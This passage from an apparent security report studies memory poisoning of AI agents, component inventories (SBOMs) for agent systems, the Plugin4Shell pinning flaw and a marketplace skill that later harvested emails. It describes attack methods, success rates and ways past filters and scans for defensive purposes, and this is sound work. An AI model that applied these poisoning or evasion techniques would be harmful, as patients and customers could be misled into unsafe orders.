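*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested MINJA under less favourable conditions. The agent answered questions from hospital records, and all staff shared its memory. The planted records directed it to look up one patient in place of another, like the mix-up between customers 41 and 417. The test used a single pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in about 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six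 genuine records already in the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to under 7% and zero, respectively.

The agent retrieved three records per question, and genuine records usually filled those places. When it retrieved ten, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison. That seems right for patients with a long history. But the home-care agent searches only one customer's records at a time, and a new customer has hardly any, so her memory is closer to the empty one in the test.

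In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one planted conversation could still affect an agent's answers when its memory held many others. They filled the memory with invented conversations on 19 subjects, planted the attack, and kept adding conversations about other subjects. Then they asked about 50 questions on the targeted subject and repeated the whole process ten times. The main test used MemoryOS, a research memory system, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On average, the search returned the planted record for 46.5% of questions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 76.6% of those, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of questions overall. On another memory system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The attack also weakened as more questions were asked, with the search returning the record for 61% of first questions but only 35% of the first fifty.

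Real attackers would often have a harder task than Tian and colleagues, who had full access to the model while composing the attack. Text composed for the 7B model failed completely on the 3B and 14B versions, though composing it on two sizes of model at once restored much of the effect. The attack also suits systems that store conversations word for word. Mem0 and AWS store facts that a model has extracted, and extraction would probably destroy a carefully tuned string of text. A plain false sentence, like the one about the booking company, could pass through intact.

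*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Mem0 and a research system called A-mem. The tests used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and three open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss 20B. Each search returned ten records. With Llama, planting statements that there was no information on a topic cut the average score by 73% on Mem0 but only 14% on A-mem. Planting real records with their words shuffled into nonsense cut Mem0's score by 38%, perhaps because they took the places of useful ones. When the attackers planted one false answer for each question, scores fell by 40% to 52% across both systems and all three models.

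The scores were low even without an attack. Mem0 with Llama scored 23.6 out of 100 on a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. For the attacks on general topics, Piehl and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had seen earlier conversations and could plant records to match them, so nearly every search returned at least one planted record. Few outsiders have that much access, unless the server is as open as Mem0's version 1.0.0. The study was published in February 2026, two months before Mem0 redesigned its memory, so the comparison with A-mem may no longer hold.

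Filtering records before they enter memory has given mixed results. Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score how trustworthy each new record was. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, but 54 of the 82 were poisoned. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that covers ten agents, found that planted records corrupted 55% to 67% of answers without a defence and 27% with a filter. Records that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users, which is a concern for agents with many plugins.

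Labelling a record's source is another partial defence. Arcade's warning label cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, but the result is hard to generalise because AAIF's account omits the model and the size of the memory. Even with a warning, how much weight the text gets still depends on the model.

AAIF recommends limiting what each record can be used for. A memory may be good enough to help explain something, but it should not be enough by itself to authorise a change to a live system. For example, the home-care agent could rely on memory for a delivery time but check allergies against the company's care file before ordering medicine.

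These percentages are poor predictions for any particular product. The experiments that name their models used small or inexpensive ones, mostly with synthetic conversations or a handful of records, and companies now deploy much stronger models. A stronger model may be better at spotting a suspicious instruction, but it has no obvious way to recognise a plausible, harmless-sounding false statement. Comparisons within each study, such as the effect of genuine history or of retrieving more records, are more likely to apply to other systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly concludes that saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

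### When no software is defective

Mem0 could fix its missing login by changing code, but a poisoned record may leave no faulty code to fix. Suppose the home-care agent compares cold remedies online and reads "People who get a rash from aspirin can safely take this one" in a review, and the memory service saves the claim. Months later, customer 41 has a cold, the search returns the claim beside her allergy record, and the agent orders a remedy that contains aspirin.

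Every part worked as designed. The browsing tool returned the page accurately, the service extracted a claim, the search found a relevant record, and the model used what it received. An investigator who compared each program with its published version would find no difference. Deleting the record would fix the immediate problem, but the same software could save a similar claim the next day.

The developer could have prevented the harm by stopping the agent from saving claims it found on web pages, the provider by storing each claim's source with it, and the home-care company by having a person approve medicine orders. But each can reply that it followed normal practice and that the others could have acted too. The reviewer may be impossible to find, and may have made an honest mistake without thinking of agents.

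Evidence of what caused a failure also becomes harder to find over time. Tian and colleagues point out that a planted record keeps affecting the agent after the developer has repaired the tool that delivered it. *A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence, addresses the problem that a harmful record can look harmless when reviewed on its own, because it takes effect only in a particular context. The agent can then store the wrong result in memory as a precedent. If it records that customer 41 took the remedy and reported no problem, later searches may return that record instead of the review.

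Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated poisoning shows up in metadata rather than in the text. A hosted provider could look for patterns in that metadata across many accounts, while a developer sees only its own. That would strengthen the case for holding the provider responsible for a large attack, but not for a single false review, which produces no pattern.

When the software has no defect, an investigation has to look beyond the code, because someone may still have been careless. Poisoning is now a well-known risk, and customers may reasonably criticise a provider that chooses to discard the source of each record. The sentence "User has no medicine allergies" could be in customer 41's file because a stranger wrote it through an unprotected server, because the developer filed another customer's record under her number, because the provider's model inferred it from a casual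 remark, or because her daughter said so and was wrong. The text would be the same in each case, but a different party would have made the mistake. Latimer told Zorz that tracing a poisoning attack mostly means finding out where the memory came from. The service can show this only if it saved the source with the sentence.

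## Listing the components of an agent

After the Log4Shell flaw became public, many organisations could not tell which of their systems contained Log4j. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to provide this information by listing a system's components, including those inside other components. An agent developer similarly needs to know which of its agents use a particular skill or memory service. It also needs to know which firm made each component, because that firm may have to help with repairs or contribute to compensation.

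### The 2026 minimum elements

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* is the most widely endorsed description of what an SBOM should contain. The American cybersecurity agency published it on 29 July 2026 with 17 other agencies, and the group spans 14 countries. The document replaces a 2021 list and increases the number of data fields from seven to 17. It creates no legal duty, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have an SBOM from December 2027.

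Eight of the fields describe each component, starting with its name and its producer, the entity that created it. The 2021 list had a "supplier" field instead, which some people took to mean the distributor. For the home-care agent's ordering skill, the distributor is a marketplace and the producer is whoever wrote the skill. If the person compiling the list cannot identify the producer, they should record the component's provenance as unknown.

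The version field identifies one exact release. The identifiers field holds the IDs that vulnerability databases use, and it can also hold the ID of a single source code commit. A commit ID would have helped users of OpenMemory, the discontinued Mem0 component, because the official record of its worst flaw identifies the fix only by commit.

Two fields hold a hash and the method used to compute it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a buyer can check that the installed file is the one listed. The remaining fields give the licence and the dependency relationship, meaning which components need which others to work.

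The other nine fields describe the list itself: its author, version and date, the tool and format the author used, the author's digital signature (explained in the next section), and the generation context. The generation context records whether the author compiled the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a finished product. In the SolarWinds and xz attacks, the finished product contained something that the source code did not, so a list compiled from source code may not match the product that customers run.

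Hash, licence, signature and generation context are new since 2021. The 2021 version required only a product's direct dependencies, while the new one requires all components at every level. Readers should then be able to conclude that the product contains no components missing from the list.

The 2021 version had a single category for gaps, "known unknowns", but authors should now also state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. A buyer can press a supplier to disclose a withheld version number, but can do little about an unknown one except look elsewhere. CISA and its partners say buyers may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

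### What the G7 guidance adds for AI

These elements apply to AI systems as they do to any software, but they have no place for a model's training data or for the information that an agent sends to outside services. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI* to fill such gaps. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

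| Cluster | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The list itself: author, date, tool, signature |
| System-level properties | The system's components, data flow, data usage and intended application |
| Models | Each model's producer, version, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
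| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results, uptime and response times |

The system-level cluster is the most useful for an agent. Its components element covers models, databases and other software tools. Its data-flow element describes what passes between them, including the interfaces of external services. For the home-care agent, the data-flow entry would show that whole conversations about customers' health go to the memory provider and a few short records come back. The data-usage element covers what happens to the information afterwards, such as whether anyone uses it to improve a model and what the external interfaces log. A link to the supplier's documentation satisfies this element, so the quality of the entry depends on that documentation.

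The working group also considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. It recognised that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system, particularly an agent, could do. But it did not adopt the element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal published the following month, argues that an inventory of what an agent is allowed to do is missing. *AgentFlow* (2026) would record which tools each agent can call and how memory spreads information. A developer can write that an agent "can order medicines without a person's approval" even if countries struggle to agree on a scale of autonomy.

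### Where agents do not fit the method

A developer who uses a hosted memory service has no file to hash, so under the 2026 elements the hash should be marked as unknown. The version may also be unknown, because the provider can change its software many times without changing the version number of the interface that customers use. CISA and its partners acknowledge that issuing a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both the provider and its customers. They suggest that customers could automatically fetch a snapshot of the current component list.

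OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, lets US federal agencies ask for SBOMs in their purchasing contracts. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), an agency that requests an SBOM from a cloud provider should specify that it cover the live production environment. Private buyers could use the same wording.

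An ordinary SBOM can also look complete when it isn't. An agent usually reaches a memory service through a client library, a small package that the provider publishes. The tool that generates the SBOM finds the library and records its version and hash. But the software that selects which allergy record to return for customer 41 runs on the provider's machines, so the tool doesn't record it.

The contents of the memory are a separate difficulty. A record such as "User has no medicine allergies" can change what an agent orders, but it isn't a component with a producer and a release number. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" with an optional hash of the memory's initial state, which would reveal tampering with content that the developer loaded in advance. However, the home-care agent's memory starts empty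 and is expected to change, so a hash taken after each conversation would show only that it had changed. Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, observe that there is no widely accepted idea of what makes a long-term memory trustworthy. It seems better to list the memory service and its rules, and to keep the source of each record with the record. This also keeps customers' health information out of a document that other firms will read.

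If an agent can choose plugins at run time, a list compiled when it was built will not include those it finds later. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a list for each run, recording which skills the agent had available, which it selected and which versions it used. This would be very useful to an investigator, but nobody can review it before the run. A developer can avoid most of the problem by limiting the agent to plugins on the list compiled at build time. For an agent that orders medicines, that limit is worth the lost flexibility.

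An MCP server needs a fuller entry than a code package does. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that the entry should include the names, descriptions and inputs of the server's tools, since the model reads these when deciding what to do. Otherwise a tool's description could change while the server's entry stayed the same.

The 2026 elements also allow authors to leave out files that are not code, though authors may choose to include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This is sensible for icons and manuals but risky for skills, which are mostly text. Most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined contained no malicious code, so a developer could follow the guidance and still leave out the file that carries the attack. An agent's component list should include any text that the model may follow as an instruction.

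An agent's components can be listed in an existing format. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes skill entries in CycloneDX, one of the two common formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM). Each entry includes the skill's dependencies, its declared permissions and a hash of its content, though the host program might not enforce those permissions.

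### A component record for the home-care agent

The software firm that built the home-care agent could first run an SBOM generator on the finished product, which would find most of the code packages. It would then add the hosted services, skills, instructions and settings by hand. It could check for missing services by reviewing the agent's passwords, keys and outgoing connections, since an outside service normally needs at least one of them. The firm would mark each gap as unknown or withheld, sign the list, and update it with every release and whenever a supplier announced a change.

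The table shows a shortened version, without the ordinary code packages. The last column records what each part can do, as *AgentRiskBOM* and *AgentFlow* recommend.

| Component | Producer | Version | Hash | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent application | Software firm | 3.4.0 | Recorded | Order supplies and medicines and send reminders, without a person's approval |
| Instructions and settings | Software firm | 3.4.0 | Recorded | Direct the model; set where each customer's records are |
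| Language model | Model company | Dated release | Unknown (hosted) | Choose tools and write messages |
| Memory client library | Memory provider | 2.3.1 | Recorded | Send conversations to the memory service and fetch records |
| Memory service | Memory provider | Unknown, behind interface version 2 | Unknown (hosted) | Write, rank and return customers' records |
| Ordering skill | Unknown provenance; name of marketplace account recorded | None given; copied on 3 November 2026 | Recorded for every file, including text | Submit orders through the company's account |
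| Ordering interface | Medical supplier | 5 | Unknown (hosted) | Accept and confirm orders |

The home-care company can see two risks even in this short version: nobody knows who wrote the skill that spends its money, and no person approves the medicines.

The full entry for the memory service follows. Fields marked "Minimum elements" come from the July 2026 list, and fields marked "AI guidance" come from the G7 document. Fields marked "Added" appear in neither.

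| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Hosted customer-memory service | Minimum elements |
| Producer | The memory provider's full legal name | Minimum elements |
| Version | Interface version 2; version of the provider's software unknown | Minimum elements |
| Identifiers | Provider's product code and service address; no common identifier found | Minimum elements |
| Hash value and algorithm | Unknown; the software firm has no file to hash | Minimum elements |
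| Licence | Proprietary; terms of 1 September 2026 | Minimum elements |
| Dependency relationship | The agent application needs this service to prepare its prompts | Minimum elements |
| Data flow | Receives each conversation with the customer's number; returns up to five records | AI guidance |
| Data usage | Provider's model writes records from conversations; provider states that it does not train models on them | AI guidance |
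| Security controls | Access by key; encrypted storage and connections | AI guidance |
| Vulnerability referencing | Address of the provider's security notices | AI guidance |
| Retention | Until the software firm deletes a record, then 30 days in backups | Added |
| Customer separation | One path per customer, ending in a slash; searches must stay within the path; last tested on 20 November 2026 | Added |
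| Who may write records | Provider's model, from coordinators' conversations; coordinators by hand; text from web pages and plugins excluded | Added |
| Sub-suppliers | Cloud host named; maker of the model that writes records withheld | Added |
| Change notice | 30 days for changes to how the service writes, searches or deletes records; none for other updates | Added |

Each added field addresses a kind of failure that has already occurred or easily could. The retention field matters because Mem0's command to delete all of a user's memories once left most of a long history in place. A company that has promised to erase a customer's details cannot detect such a failure unless it knows what the service should have done.

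Customer separation concerns the mix-up between customers 41 and 417. The settings file for that release would show whether the software firm left out the final slash, and the file's hash helps show that nobody has changed the file since.

The field that lists who may write records addresses memory poisoning. If it includes "web pages", a reviewer could ask why a stranger's product review should influence a medicine order.

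Sub-suppliers matter because harm can start with a firm the customer has never heard of, as Vercel's customers discovered when intruders got into Vercel through Context.ai. The change-notice field is for redesigns like Mem0's in April 2026. After that redesign, an agent that relied on the service to replace old facts could start using outdated addresses even though its developer had changed nothing.

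Most of the entry is still the provider's own statements, but the record makes them specific enough to test. The next section covers that testing.

### Whether firms produce accurate lists

Many firms have started to produce SBOMs. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in late 2025, received 334 responses. About 78% of respondents said their organisation had begun, including 44% that were still running pilots or limited programmes. Only 9% described a mature, fully automated practice. These figures are probably higher than for software firms overall, since about two-thirds of respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 employees and more than 80% for companies that the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects.

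Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, also reports growth, with automated SBOM generation rising by 30% between the last two editions of its survey of security practices. The starting point seems to have been low. Williams and Migues (2025) report in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* that only 21% of the 121 organisations in the earlier edition carried out the activity closest to delivering an SBOM.

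The lists can differ greatly depending on the tool. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each result with the project's lockfile, which names the exact version of every dependency. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found 99% of the dependencies on average, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. On the Rust projects, all three found at least 84%.

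Much of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft and Trivy often leave out packages that programmers use only to write and test the software. Leaving them out is reasonable in a list of what customers run, but Syft does so for only some package managers, and a bug causes Trivy to include some of them anyway. A buyer who compared a cdxgen list with a Trivy list might conclude that one product had three times as many parts as the other.

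SBOM tools are likely to miss skills more often than ordinary packages. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). Half of the images included packages installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations. A developer who copies a skill into a folder is also installing it by hand, usually without a lockfile.

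The most serious gap for accountability is the missing supplier name. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier field for any component. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) finds that supplier names are also missing from the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences.

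The July 2026 document says data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate SBOMs, which looks too optimistic, at least for the producer field. The tests used tools that predate the final 2026 elements, so newer versions may do better. Meanwhile, a developer can fill in the producers of an agent's services and plugins by hand, since there are usually far fewer of these than code packages.

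### Whether anyone uses them

Firms use SBOMs much less than they produce them. In ENISA's survey, 39% of respondents never received an SBOM for off-the-shelf software, another 39% rarely did, and 2% always did. Only 7% said they had closed the gap between generating and using SBOMs. When asked who used the lists, 34% named security teams but only 5% named procurement, the department that could refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't provide one.

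Williams and Migues found even less use at nine companies that were already working on supply-chain security. They interviewed 61 employees and scored each practice from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted). Delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19. Using other firms' SBOMs averaged 0.03, which is what would result if one company had just started and the other eight had done nothing. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023, so use may have grown, but the European survey suggests it is still uncommon.

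*Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), explains why the market has been slow to produce component lists for AI. Suppliers have little reason to invest in detailed lists until customers ask for them, and customers cannot ask for anything precise until there is agreement on what a list should contain. Without pressure from buyers, a working group's effort to agree on the contents could become an academic exercise. But if buyers demanded lists first, each might want a different one, and suppliers would have good reason to resist.

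Friedman and Leiserson propose doing both at once. An open working group would decide what the inventory should contain, while contracts would immediately require suppliers to keep their own inventories and use them to answer questions. A payment-card industry security standard already does something similar, requiring an inventory of third-party software components without prescribing its form. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge a weakness, which is that buyers must take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he knows the practical problems well but is also an advocate.

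The memo argues that the G7 guidance cannot serve as a baseline because it is voluntary. This objection is not very convincing, because the 2026 minimum elements create no requirements either. The memo's complaint that the guidance is vague is better founded, since two firms could fill in "security controls" in completely different ways and a program could not compare the results.

Friedman and Leiserson's suggested fields cover models and datasets but not memory services. Their model contract clause is broader and includes retrieval resources, tools and services. They also note that a difference between the list and the product can by itself be a breach of contract. That would give memory providers a reason to keep their entries accurate, but also a reason to disclose as little as possible. Few buyers have tested how providers would react, since only 10% of ENISA's respondents had made SBOMs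 mandatory in their supplier contracts.

### Cost, secrecy and unread lists

When the American government's budget office issued the January 2026 memorandum, its director, Russell Vought, called the previous rules on software security "unproven and burdensome". The memorandum ended a requirement for suppliers to sign a standard security statement. It left each agency to decide whether to require SBOMs, as the earlier rules had, according to Inside Government Contracts. In Europe, 28% of ENISA's respondents saw SBOMs as a mandatory burden, rising to 36% in large organisations, although 42% called them a defensive necessity.

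Critics are partly right to call SBOMs unproven, because the studies of accuracy and adoption do not measure whether firms with SBOMs suffer fewer incidents or recover from them faster. Automation can reduce the cost, and nearly three-quarters of ENISA's respondents had at least partly automated generating their lists. An agent developer still has to write some entries by hand, but the home-care agent has only a handful. Most of the effort would probably go into getting answers from the memory provider, which a careful buyer would need anyway.

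Suppliers also worry about secrecy. Many large model companies treat their training data as a trade secret, and a memory provider may not want competitors to know whose model it uses. A detailed list could help attackers too. But suppliers can restrict who sees an SBOM and mark fields as withheld. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields for training data even if most suppliers leave them blank, because a visible gap puts some pressure on the supplier.

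Some blanks are more acceptable than others. The home-care company could accept a withheld model name if the provider promised notice before changing the model. Accepting a blank for retention or customer separation would be unreasonable, because the company could not then tell customers what happens to their health information.

The evidence supports the complaint that few people read these lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI does little unless it is connected to tools that track vulnerabilities. An unread list can still save time when someone urgently needs to find a component, but only if it is up to date.

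An agent developer can help keep the list current by having the agent's software check it at every startup. The software can compare the installed skills and settings with the list and block any that are missing from it or have a different hash. An outdated list would then stop the agent from working properly until somebody corrected it. The check cannot cover the hosted memory service, which has no hash to compare, so the developer has to rely on the provider's change notices and run its own tests.

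## Verifying components and providers' claims

The component record for the home-care agent lists the ordering skill's hash, which anyone can check against a file, and when the memory provider erases its backups, which only the provider can see. Software makers already have good checks for files. A hash shows that a file is unchanged, a signature shows who signed it, and a provenance statement shows how it was built, but a harmful component can pass all three checks.

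### Hashes and pinning

Comparing hashes is the easiest check. The software firm recorded the ordering skill's hashes when it copied the files on 3 November, and it can recompute them at any time. A match shows that the files have not changed since then, though the skill may have been harmful from the start. The firm also has to keep the recorded hashes where an attacker cannot reach them. The attacker who replaced the Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache could also have replaced a hash stored beside it.

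Pinning a plugin usually relies on a hash too. The marketplace's entry gives the 40-character hash of a reviewed commit, which is a snapshot of the plugin's code. The agent should then install only that snapshot, whatever the author publishes later.

In 2026 researchers at AIR found that four leading coding agents requested a plugin's pinned commit, the version that had been reviewed, but never confirmed that they had received it. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw, someone who controlled the plugin's repository, where its code is stored, could make the request deliver different code. The agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version. The victim did not have to click on anything and could have followed every recommended practice.

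An attacker did need control of the repository, for example through a stolen account or a handover like event-stream's. AIR says attackers could get this control often enough, citing 925 skills in use whose repositories had been taken over. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, so it benefits from a large number. Its technical claim that only a change to the agent fully restores the protection is easier to accept, because the agent turns the pin into files. A marketplace can block part of the attack by restricting where plugins are stored.

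The repair is one line of code, as Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains. After fetching the plugin, the agent works out which commit it actually has and stops if that differs from the pin. The four vendors responded very differently:

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 | Nine release notes, none about the flaw |
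| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August | A line in the public list of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found by 27 September | Nothing found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product | Told AIR on 4 August |

The dates come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages. The site found no CVE number and no vendor advisory for the flaw. A developer who matched a component list against vulnerability databases would therefore have received no warning, and one who read Anthropic's release notes would have seen no reason to hurry. Digital Matters also notes that GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository. GitHub may well have believed this, but nobody had checked the claim against the program's behavior.

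The startup check described in the previous section would have caught the substitution, because it computes the hash of the files actually on the machine. A check that only read the version number in the agent's settings would have missed it.

### Signatures

A publisher signs a file by using a secret key to produce a short code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The buyer therefore doesn't need to obtain each new hash through a separate trusted route, as they would with a hash alone.

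The buyer needs to know whose signature to expect. The stranger who published postmark-mcp could have signed every version with his own valid key. Only a rule such as "accept this package from Postmark and nobody else" would have rejected it. A thief who has the publisher's key can also produce valid signatures, and a publisher can sign infected software itself, as SolarWinds did with its updates.

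Sigstore, a free public signing service, reduces the risk of key theft by replacing long-lived signing keys with short-lived ones. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or an automated build service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. A publisher can also use the log to detect releases it didn't make, but only if someone monitors it.

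A signature on the ordering skill would be useful mainly because the author is unknown. It would not reveal the author's legal name, but it would show whether the next version came from the same account. If it came from a different account, the software firm could stop and ask why.

### One provenance statement, field by field

Build provenance is a signed statement about the source code and steps used to build a file, which a signature on the finished file alone doesn't show. The service that built the file usually writes this statement. The in-toto standard defines a general format for signed statements about software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain. The statement is often signed using Sigstore.

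Suppose the memory provider publishes such a statement for version 2.3.1 of its client library. The entries below are invented, but the fields come from SLSA's first full version.

| Field | Entry | What the software firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | File name and hash of the library, version 2.3.1 | That the statement is about the file it downloaded |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | How to read the remaining fields |
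| Build type | The build service's standard release procedure | Which kind of build took place |
| External parameters | The provider's public repository; release tag 2.3.1; the file of build instructions | That the build started from the expected project |
| Internal parameters | The build service's own settings | Usually nothing, though they can help an investigator |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact source commit; the tools and packages fetched during the build | Which source code to inspect |
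| Builder | Identifier of the hosted build service | Whether it trusts the party that wrote the statement |
| Metadata | Run number; start and finish times | Which build log to request after a failure |
| Signature | Certificate issued to the build service for this run | That nobody has altered the statement |

The firm's software would first verify the signature and confirm that it belongs to the build service. Next, it would compute the downloaded file's hash and compare it with the subject. Last, it would compare the builder and the external parameters with values the firm had recorded in advance. This last check is needed even if the statement looks valid, because an impostor can build a fake library from his own repository on the same service and receive a truthful statement in which only the repository's name is suspicious.

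SLSA also grades the build. At Build Level 1, a provenance statement exists but may be unsigned. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the instructions a project supplies. Even at Level 3, the list of resolved dependencies may be incomplete.

Provenance would have helped with xz, since part of that backdoor was only in a release file that the attacker had prepared himself. A provenance statement from a hosted build service could not have accurately linked that file to the public source. Provenance would have been less reliable against the SolarWinds intruders, who were inside the build system and might have controlled the statement as well. In the event-stream attack, the malicious code was in the published release of a dependency of event-stream but not in that dependency's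 public source. Provenance for event-stream alone would have shown nothing wrong, but requiring provenance for its dependencies too could have exposed the mismatch. Provenance would not stop a maintainer from putting malicious code in the public source itself.

Provenance is less useful for skills than for code packages. A skill is mostly text that goes from a repository to the user without a build, so a provenance statement can add little beyond the repository and the commit. For the memory service, the statement covers only the client library. A provider could also produce provenance for its hosted software, but customers could not compare the hash with the running software. Some cloud hardware can sign a measurement of the software it has loaded, which would narrow this gap if the provider used it.

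### What a scan can see

Hashes, signatures and provenance do not show what a component does. Marketplace scans examine its content and catch a lot of crude malware, but they cover only what is present at the time of the scan.

AIR tested this limit in June 2026 with a harmless skill, the one that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill offered to design web pages and told the agent to consult a design tool's documentation on a site that AIR controlled, which had a name resembling the real tool's. After the skill passed review and people installed it, AIR changed the documentation page. As Constantin reports, the new content only collected users' email addresses, and AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, helped by an Instagram advertisement.

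Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found the file still publicly available in September. AIR is the only source for the number of agents. Hoppe also points out that each instruction in the skill was good practice for a new and changing tool, and that an honest author could have written the same file. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where the real documentation was.

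A stricter scanner would not solve this problem, because the page was harmless at the time of the scan. A hash of the skill would not help either, because the harmful instructions were outside the skill file, which never changed. A marketplace could require authors to include any instructions in the skill itself, so that the hash covers them. A developer could also restrict which addresses the agent may contact while using a skill. The ordering skill in the home-care case needs to reach only the medical supplier, so this restriction would not interfere with it. The restriction would be less practical for a research agent, which has to read pages that nobody has approved.

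### Signing the origin of a memory

A memory record needs some form of provenance more than a code package does, because its text does not reveal where it came from. Labelling the record "source: web page" helps only while the label stays attached, and the label tends to disappear when the agent summarises ten records into one or copies a sentence into a new note.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for making hostile text look trustworthy, and describes three ways it can happen. The agent may rewrite the text in its own words, which makes it look like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat the text in its output. An attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Checking whether a record looks malicious fails in all three cases because the laundered text looks ordinary.

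The proposal is to fix what a record may be used for at the moment of writing. A program outside the model, the monitor, gives each record an origin according to the channel it came through:

| Origin | What the record may do |
|---|---|
| The user, or a trusted tool | Support an action such as a payment or an order |
| The agent's own notes | Inform the agent, but not authorise an action |
| Anything else, such as a web page | Nothing that has consequences outside the conversation |

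Anything derived from an untrusted record stays untrusted, however often the agent rewrites it. A tool's output is also untrusted if any of its inputs was. The monitor applies this rule without examining what happens inside the tool, so it will sometimes label a harmless result untrusted.

An agent that could never act on outside information would be of little use, so the proposal includes two exceptions to the restriction. The agent may act if two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, or if the user approves the specific action. Sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. Each user approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and can be used only once. The monitor records each decision in a log where every entry contains the hash of the previous one, so later edits can be detected.

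In the home-care case, the product review that misled the agent about aspirin would be an untrusted record. The agent could not order the remedy based on that review unless, for example, the company's care file and a pharmacy database both confirmed that the product suited customer 41. The agent could still tell her that the remedy was safe, because Louck leaves answers out of scope. That is a serious omission, since she might buy the medicine herself.

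### What the proof covers

Louck defines the weakness in earlier defences mathematically. A defence D gives each record x a level of authority D(x), on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is malleable if some laundering step τ gives D(τ(x)) > D(x), meaning an attacker can raise a record's authority without the consent of a user or trusted source. The safety condition is that no untrusted record causes a consequential action without the two confirmations or the user's approval.

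A program called a model checker then tried every sequence of events in a small simulated system with three places for records, up to two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. When the system judged records by their content or by a traceable link to their source, the checker found that writing an untrusted record, paraphrasing it and then acting on it broke the condition. The condition also failed when the system did not fix each record's origin as the record was written. With the full proposal, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the condition.

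Three records are very few, so Louck adds an inductive argument. The checker started from every state that satisfies the condition, including states the system would never reach, and confirmed that no single step leads to a state that violates it. Extending this to any number of records and sessions still depends on reasoning by hand, which looks sound because none of the steps refers to the number of records. Louck says that a fully machine-checked proof of the general case has not yet been done.

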